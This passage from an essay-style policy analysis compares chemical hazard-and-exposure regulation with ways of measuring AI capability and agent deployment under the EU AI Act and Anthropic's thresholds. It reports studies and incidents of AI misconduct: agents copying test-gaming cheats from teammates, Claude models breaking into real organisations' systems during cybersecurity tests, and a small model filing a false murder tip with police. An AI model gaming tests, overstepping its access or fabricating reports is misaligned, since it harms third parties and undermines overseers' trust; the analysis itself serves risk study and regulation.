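Each threshold describes what a particular kind of person could do with the model, compared with what they could do without it. For CB-2, the comparison is with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The fixed date matters because if Anthropic compared each model with the one before, every release might seem to add only a little, and none would ever cross the threshold.

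The thresholds don't include a test score. Anthropic says the field is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the later verdict on Mythos 5.2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in advance. EPA had a similar problem with its testing rule for cumene. A company may judge its own models this way, but a regulator who imposed duties on the same basis would probably end up in court.

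A threshold with numbers in it can still require subjective judgement. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. When Anthropic applied an earlier version in February 2026, it said that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz disputes the company's more recent verdict, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

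Anthropic partly makes up for the uncertainty by taking precautions early. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5, although it had placed the model below CB-2. This resembles ECHA's practice of making realistic worst-case assumptions when data are missing. But Anthropic can change both the precautions and the thresholds, and it revised the wording of CB-2 in May 2026. The company writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers need to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. The gaps German authorities found in REACH dossiers suggest this would be wise.

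A fixed threshold also becomes less useful for distinguishing between models as they improve. Anthropic now treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, from its mid-range line, as having CB-1 capabilities. Once most new models exceed a threshold, it no longer helps a regulator decide which of them deserve more attention. A law would then have to set higher thresholds or rely more on how people use the models.

### Capability is also what customers pay for

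People buy AI agents for their capabilities, whereas liver toxicity is not a reason to buy a solvent. Obligations that increase with capability might therefore seem to penalize quality.

In chemistry too, the property that makes a substance useful is often the one that makes it hazardous, which weakens this objection. PFAS are useful because their bonds hardly break, which is also why they persist in the environment. A pesticide has to be toxic to its target. Constantin gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that was developed from toxins in snake venom.

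A law can also set obligations by measuring particular dangerous abilities instead of general skill. An agent can repair software without being able to explain how to grow a virus, and its maker could improve it a great deal without bringing it any closer to CB-1. Useful and dangerous abilities are harder to separate in biology, where developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters sent almost all biology questions to an older, weaker model, and some users found that harmless sessions stopped mid-task. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules for the filters and cut these diversions by about 85%, though it still blocks some work in virology and toxicology. This is a real drawback of regulating by capability, because the researchers who lose those answers are the ones who would benefit most from the model.

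A model's benefits should affect what regulators do about its hazard, but not how they measure it. Ferrigno and colleagues estimate the size of a risk before weighing it against the benefits, and the National Research Council likewise separates risk assessment from risk management. A vaccine laboratory may have an excellent reason to use a dangerous model, but the model is just as dangerous there. A duty to test also need not limit sales. REACH's tonnage bands determine how much testing a chemical requires without limiting how much of it can be sold.

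The objection is right about one difference between chemicals and AI models. A company whose solvent damages the liver can look for another that removes grease just as well. A developer often cannot remove a model's dangerous knowledge without losing the useful part, so it has to control who gets access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The EU similarly lets factories use carcinogens but keeps them out of products for the general public.

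## Measured deployment as the counterpart of exposure

A capability test can show that an agent is able to delete a database, but not how many databases it can access or how often people run the agent. For chemicals, the equivalent information is exposure, which REACH approximates by tonnes per year. The closest equivalent in AI law so far is the number of users, which EU officials can consider alongside capability under the AI Act.

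### Reach in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every provider must follow rules on transparency and copyright, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, starts from Recital 110 in the Act's preamble, where legislators wrote that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". This is close to saying that risk depends on hazard and exposure.

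The AI Act's articles themselves give capability more weight. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe the two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk under Article 51. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume this once the model's training exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

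Five of the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act concern the model itself, including its size, training, results in capability tests and the tools it can use. The other two concern users. Officials consider whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, and they presume that it does once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. They also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no figure.

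Reaching 10,000 business users has much weaker consequences than reaching a tonnage threshold. A chemical company that passes 100 tonnes automatically has to propose a list of studies. When an AI developer signs up its 10,000th business user, its model is presumed to meet one of seven criteria, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it. The count also ignores what kind of business each user is, so a florist counts as much as a bank.

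It is unclear whether reach alone could make a model a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Under Recital 111, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary, though not sufficient, and they think the legislators made a mistake. People have used image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of others. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when better ones come out, even if just as many people still use it.

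On balance, the text supports their reading. Article 51 lets the Commission act on an equivalent impact, but the risk still has to meet the definition, and a recital cannot override an article. A very popular model of moderate ability would probably not face the extra duties.

The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, is another EU law with a threshold based purely on reach. Its strictest duties start at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, date the decision to 31 August 2026 and list the resulting duties, which include risk assessments and independent audits. ChatGPT's search function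 alone had 159.1 million users, about three and a half times the threshold, and the whole product has more. A user count can therefore trigger legal duties for an AI product without any test of its capabilities.

### Counting the users of a model

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, sending it input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose software sends requests to the model, but not people who read an AI-written article or receive an automated decision. Röttger and colleagues exclude this second group because counting them would put every internet user within reach of every major model, making the measure useless to a regulator.

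The definition suits the harm Röttger and colleagues have in mind, which is mainly bias. A single conversation with a chatbot that leans slightly to one side in politics hardly matters, but millions of them might shift public opinion. A model need not be especially capable to have this effect. The researchers think such harm is almost certainly happening already through ordinary use, although reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

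They propose that whoever makes a model available to users should report monthly counts, even if another company developed it.

| How people get to the model | What the provider counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An app or website with accounts | Registered users who send more than N requests | Few, since one account is usually one person |
| An app or website without accounts | Internet addresses that send more than N requests | One person can use several addresses |
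| An API | Account holders who make more than N requests | One account can serve a product with many users |

N is a minimum that excludes people who tried the model once. Röttger and colleagues want it above 1 but low enough to include casual users. The count is least reliable for an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model, because a single account may belong to a company whose own app has a million users. But that company also makes the model available, so it would have to report those users itself. The authority would then add up each model's figures across all providers, whereas REACH sets testing duties by each company's tonnage alone. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

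Officials would have to set two thresholds. The first determines which providers must report. Röttger and colleagues suggest a figure in the thousands of users, counted across all of a provider's models, and expect it to cover hundreds of providers. Once covered, a provider would have to keep reporting until it could show that its user numbers had fallen. The second determines when a model's total reach starts to count towards systemic risk, and they suggest setting it in the millions of users.

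Both figures are guesses. Hardly any public data exist on how many people in the EU use each model, and the authority won't have any until providers have to report. So Röttger and colleagues propose that providers report for several months before officials set the thresholds.

Röttger and colleagues reject public figures, although these would be easier to collect. Downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, search traffic and mentions on social media measure popularity, but they don't show how many people used a model in a given month or how many of those people were in the EU. Closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, have no downloads to count. Surveys would avoid relying on providers, but people who know they use ChatGPT seldom know which model version is answering them. The authority would also have to survey a large sample about once a month.

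Counting each model's users separately creates a loophole. If the second threshold is 5 million users, a developer with 12 million spread evenly over three models does not reach it, because each model has only 4 million. This could happen unintentionally, because developers replace models so often that their users are usually spread over several versions. Counting users by model family or by developer would solve the problem, but the AI Act's duties apply to individual models. Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the Act allows officials to demand such reports at all.

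### Why user counts fit agents badly

The number of chatbot users is a rough guide to the amount of use, because a person has to type the questions and read the answers. An agent can keep working while its user is asleep. Use can also be heavy when the user is present. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Each of them counts as one user, as does someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe.

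One person can also run many agents. In early 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz, a security company that got into its database, found only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). Counting agents instead of owners would not have measured deployment reliably, because anyone could register millions of them with a simple program. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that one Wiz researcher had his agent register a million accounts, which may be most of the total.

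An agent's user may be another AI system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. A chatbot that passes a medical question on to a specialist agent is that agent's user. If one person's question leads ten agents to send each other requests, the number of users counted could be anywhere from 1 to 11.

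The minimum number of requests, N, also doesn't work as intended for agents. If N is 10, someone who asks a chatbot eight questions in a month doesn't count as a user, but someone who gives an agent a single task does if the agent sends the model 40 requests to complete it. Röttger and colleagues chose to count users instead of requests because one user can make many requests, but for agents that is a reason to count requests.

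The biggest problem is that an agent often affects people who don't use it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites agents' mistakes that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Suppose 40 hospital staff use an agent that can open 300,000 patients' records. By Röttger and colleagues' definition, the agent's reach is 40, which leaves out the patients. The equivalent in chemical regulation would be to count the painters who buy a solvent but not the families who live in the painted houses. EPA's exposure criteria count workers, consumers and the general population separately.

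Röttger and colleagues are right that indirect exposure to AI-written text has no useful boundary. For agents, a regulator could draw one by counting only the people whose money, records or accounts an agent can read or change. A hospital, for example, knows how many patients it has. Counting these people would also help when an agent's user is in a different place from the people it affects. Röttger and colleagues would count only users in the EU, but an employee in Singapore can send an agent to alter a database in Lyon.

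### Other units for agents

Several other units measure what an agent does more directly. One is the tool call, a request from the model to use a tool, for instance to search a database or send an email.

| Unit | What it captures | Who can count it | How to keep the count low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | How many tasks people give the agent | The company whose product runs the agent | Combine many tasks in one long run |
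| Tool calls | How many steps the agent takes outside the model | That company and the model's provider | Put many actions into one script |
| Hours without human input | How long a mistake could go unnoticed | The company whose product runs the agent | Have the agent ask trivial questions; run several agents side by side |
| Irreversible actions | How often a mistake would be permanent | The business using the agent, or the owner of the system it acts on | Classify doubtful cases as reversible |
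| Sensitive permissions | What the agent could do, such as make payments | Whoever grants the access | Give it a web browser instead of a specific permission |

The choice of unit can reverse which of two deployments ranks as larger. Suppose five people at a travel firm supervise an agent that handles 2,000 cancellations a day. Each cancellation takes 30 tool calls and gives up one booking that the airline will not reinstate. At a software firm, 400 engineers each give an agent ten tasks a day. Each task takes 100 tool calls, and one call in 1,000 does something that nobody can undo. The software firm's deployment is larger by number of people, tasks or tool calls, but the travel firm's produces 2,000 irreversible actions a day, compared with about 400 at the software firm.

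| Per day | Travel firm | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 | 400 |
| Runs | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Tool calls | 60,000 | 400,000 |
| Irreversible actions | 2,000 | 400 |

By users, the software firm has 80 times the exposure of the travel firm. By irreversible actions, it has a fifth.

Irreversible actions are probably the best guide to harm in this table, but they are the hardest to count consistently. Nobody can unsend an email, but an apology may be enough to put a wrong one right. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but only for a few hours. Counting tool calls requires no such judgement, but a single call can do anything from correcting a spelling mistake to running a script that deletes 10,000 files. Hours depend on the speed of the model, so an agent that works twice as fast records half as many hours for the same work.

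Permissions have the advantage that an inspector can check them before the agent does anything. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a similar check for autonomy, in which assessors score the code that runs an agent and do not need to start the agent. But a permission describes what an agent could do, so it is closer to hazard than to exposure. If a law already requires tests of each configuration with its permissions, treating those permissions as exposure too would count them twice. The number of agents that hold a permission and how often they use it are better measures of exposure.

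Stein's study shows how much can be learned from public data. He collected 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, and used an AI model to sort them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mainly because developers adopted tools for operating a browser or a whole computer. The number of published packages that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

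Stein calls downloads a proxy because they count installations, not what agents then do. He had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 packages, and private tools do not appear. A developer who sets up a fresh virtual machine each morning might also add 30 downloads a month. Röttger and colleagues' case against downloads therefore holds for agents if the aim is to set a legal threshold. Downloads are much better suited to following trends, which is how Stein uses them. The type of tool is also becoming less informative about what agents do as general tools spread. A payment tool has one obvious use, while an agent with a browser can make payments and do almost anything else.

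### What Anthropic could measure

A model's provider can see more of how agents are used than the public can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's API. Claude classified each call by its risk, its autonomy and whether a person was involved, so that nobody had to read customers' data. The paper also studied sessions in Claude Code, where researchers could follow a piece of work from start to finish.

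The researchers timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A regulator who looked only at the median would have missed this increase.

The length of time agents worked rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. If capability alone determined it, it should have jumped with those releases. Anthropic suggests that users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, while the number of users was doubling. This pattern is good evidence that a law would have to measure deployment separately, because a capability test could not predict it.

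In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

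About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. A legal threshold would have to be based on the total, because a small share of a very large number can still be large. If customers' agents made a billion calls a month, 0.8% would be 8 million irreversible actions a month.

The study also points to a problem with counting hours without human input. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. It argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and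 the extra interruptions may partly reflect harder tasks. Still, a count of hours would not distinguish an engineer who watches closely without intervening from one who isn't watching.

Anthropic lists several limits. It cannot reliably link separate API requests into runs, so for most customers' agents it cannot count the runs or measure how long they lasted. It also cannot see whether someone checks an agent's work afterwards, or whether an action was real. A financial trade might be simulated, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests. The sample comes from one provider, nearly half of it is software engineering, and it gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps.

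No single company could fill in all the units. The model's provider sees tool calls, the company that runs the agent sees runs and hours, and the business that uses it knows whose records are involved. Chemical makers have the same difficulty with their customers. Röttger and colleagues' solution for APIs is for each company to report what it can see. This would also work for agents if the reports used a common label for each one.

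### What providers do not count

Some use would not appear in any provider's figures. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, and people who run them on their own machines do not report their use to anyone. Röttger and colleagues leave out individuals who host a model for themselves because they could hardly add up to millions of users. That is reasonable for chatbots, but one person with enough hardware could run thousands of agents. Customer counts also miss developers' use of models inside their own companies, including unreleased ones. Developers can measure this use; Anthropic, for example, found that its staff intervened 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. But outsiders learn such figures only if the developer publishes them.

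Rules based on computing power do not fill the gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys three sets of such rules: the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and the UK's emerging code of practice for frontier AI, which is not law. All three base duties on the computing power used to train a model, and none on the computing power used to run it afterwards.

Ansari's finding concerns only computing thresholds, and the law does take some account of deployment. Annex XIII mentions users, and the European Commission says that providers of models with systemic risk must consider the models' use in agents, though it describes its views on agents as preliminary. But the law sets no amount of agent use that automatically starts a duty, as 100 tonnes does for a chemical.

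Run-time computing would be the closest equivalent to tonnage. Providers already meter it to bill their customers, so an inspector could check the figure against invoices. But it would share tonnage's main fault, because computing used to summarise reports would count the same as computing used to move money.

Measuring deployment would be feasible, at least for companies that cooperate. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on models in use, and found that fifteen rely on technology that companies already run commercially. None was adequate against a well-resourced state running the models itself. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. Monthly totals would avoid most of that intrusion, but they would reveal less about what the agents had done.

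## When more deployment means more risk, and when it does not

Counting an agent's runs or actions helps a regulator only if more of them lead to more harm. Some harms from a chemical begin only above a threshold dose, while others rise in proportion to dose, starting from zero. The equivalent for an agent would be a curve of expected harm against amount of use. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as expected harm, the sum over all outcomes of each harm's size times its probability. They stress that the same system can pose different risks in different settings. The shape of the curve also differs between kinds of harm.

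### Independent failures

Suppose an agent that manages customer accounts deletes the wrong one once in every 10 million runs, and that what happens in one run has no effect on the others. Then

expected failures = failure rate × number of runs,

which gives 10 wrong deletions in 100 million runs and 20 in 200 million. If each deletion does about the same harm to a different customer, expected harm rises in a straight line with use. This is the case in which deployment works best as a counterpart to exposure.

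Tests before release would almost certainly miss the fault. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 test runs is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000, or about 0.1%.

Even if an agent passes every test, it may therefore still cause many failures when widely deployed. If the failure rate is p, the chance of 10,000 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003 and lower for any higher p. So after 10,000 clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million runs would produce 30,000 wrong deletions. In general, the 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so it would take about 30 million clean runs to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million. At ten cents a run, that would cost $3 million for one version of one agent.

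Models have failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They first took one answer per request with the usual randomness switched off, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

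| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The fifth model, Llama-3.2-1B, went from 16.6% to 99.5%. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could also change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A failure rate measured on one set of wordings may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

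Harm does not always grow in proportion to deployment, even when the number of failures does. If an airline redesigns its website and every copy of a booking agent misreads the new page, a year's worth of wrong cancellations could happen in one morning. The expected number over many years is the same as if they were spread out, but staff who could easily correct one mistake a day may be unable to cope with hundreds at once.

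In other cases a single failure does nearly all the damage. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one full answer. If the model gives one in every 10 million attempts on average, the chance that somebody gets it is 63% after 10 million attempts and 95% after 30 million. After 100 million it is practically certain, so further use adds very little risk.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

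If developers can't run 30 million tests, they might estimate the danger from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, which can be informative even if every answer in the test was harmless. Most of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they looked at how those probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

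An invented example shows the pattern they found. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 1 in a million chance of producing the bad answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. These chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold step in rarity.

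| Riskiest query in | Exponent | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit that line to the ten riskiest test queries.

They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safeguards wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used small samples of these to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. Forecasts that are too low are the worse mistake for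 safety. The method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also tested for misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The models answered multiple-choice questions under system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model), and the forecasts were again fairly accurate. But a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

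Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions because that takes little compute, although the model could have given the same information in other words. The forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, but real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to what works.

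The forecasts can fail even when the two sets of queries come from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took messages from real users that had been marked as toxic and split them at random into test and deployment sets. They then used the method to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

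They attribute such errors partly to the curve, which may bend upwards beyond the test data, and partly to rare kinds of input. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about a hundred. If the model's responses to ordinary prompts give no information about its responses to these rare ones, no method of extrapolating from the test can predict the failures.

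Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic messages. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

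Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the large number of samples needed to measure each probability. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model as in the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often don't have.

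None of these experiments followed an agent through hours of real work, where one early mistake can affect everything after it. For now, a developer's forecast is useful for spotting dangers before release, but a regulator could not rely on it to certify that an agent fails only once in 10 million runs. Counting failures during use would give better evidence, but only after some of the harm had happened.

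### Cheating that spreads between agents

The arithmetic so far assumes that one agent's failure does not cause another's. This can be false, because agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the assumption in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

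Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code just to pass them, and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if, for instance, its code recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

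When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One accepted cheat in the file raised the rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

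Simple arithmetic shows how this could make harm grow faster than use. Suppose every agent can see its whole team's work, and 4% of agents cheat in the first round. In the next round, an agent cheats 94% of the time if it can see that a teammate cheated, and 4% of the time otherwise.

| Agents in the team | Share who cheat in the second round | Expected cheats | Expected cheats if the agents worked alone |
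|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 45% | 7 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 87% | 56 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 94% | 241 | 10 |

Going from 4 agents to 16 multiplies the expected number of cheats by about 13, but going from 64 to 256 multiplies it by only about 4, because almost all the agents are already cheating at 64. If the same 64 agents worked in sixteen separate teams of four, they would produce about 9 cheats instead of 56. The number of agents, runs or tool calls would be the same in both cases, so a regulator would also need to know how many agents share their work.

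Vaid did not measure how cheating grows with the size of a deployment, but some of the results suggest that size alone has little effect. In teams of 256 with an empty file, 2 of 159 agents cheated. Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. If each agent always has six neighbours, doubling the size of the network need not raise the share who cheat.

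An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. One likely reason is that the rejected code showed them how to do it. Vaid also found that cheating could carry over to a new problem within the same conversation. On the second problem, 70% of agents cheated if the first had come with an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had come with an empty file. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

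Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so how companies rank may depend on the model and the setting.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The bad code harmed nobody. The experiments are good evidence that agents' failures can be far from independent, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

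### Break-ins during testing

Some serious incidents have involved no public use. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, and Anthropic added a fourth in September.

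| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
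| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models ran without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic uses in its products. The seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, for a total of at most about 240 hours. One user of a programming agent might run it for that long in a few months.

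Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not intend to release the research model generally. A rule based on the number of users would have imposed no duties for that model. Counting runs would not have helped much either, because the risk depended on whether a run had an open path to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, since most of those runs could not have gone wrong in this way.

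Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told that their environment was simulated. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The revised explanation seems more convincing, because clearer evidence that the systems were real did not change Mythos 5's behaviour much until it was unambiguous.

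Properly sealing the test environment would still have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic says. But some tests include internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

The closest chemical comparison is a factory accident, where the danger depends on what the site holds, not on what it has sold. The danger from an agent under test similarly depends on what the model can do and which systems it can reach. The damage in these cases was limited, and Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack and the filters are on. A more capable model with the same open connection could do much more damage, even if it had no customers.

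### A false tip from a small model

Harm does not require a frontier model either. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Haiku 4.5 as part of its "small, fast model class". On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and suggested that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

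Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote of "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not told it to avoid forms.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other kinds of unintended action and rates them all as much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal effects.

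One false tip does little harm, but the risk from this sort of mistake depends heavily on how many tasks agents perform. If an agent sent one false tip for every 100,000 web tasks, 10 million tasks a month would produce 100 of them. Detectives could check a few, but a large number might cause them to miss genuine tips. Small models are cheaper to run, so people may use them for bulk work like this, and a law that applied only to the most capable models would not cover them.

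### Faults that use brings to light

More use can also lower the risk of each run, because faults are found sooner. Suppose two agents each fail once in 10 million runs, and people notice one failure in ten. The first agent does 100 million runs a month. Its developer learns of the fault after about a month and ten failures, then takes two weeks to fix it, while about five more failures occur. The second agent does 1 million runs a month, so it fails about once a year and its developer probably never learns of the fault. Over a year, the first agent has about 15 failures, compared with 120 if the fault had not been fixed. That is about 13 times as many failures as the second agent has, from 100 times as much use.

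Developers do learn from misuse in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company stopped people using Claude for purposes including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The company also shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. One company's discovery can protect people from another company's models, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests.

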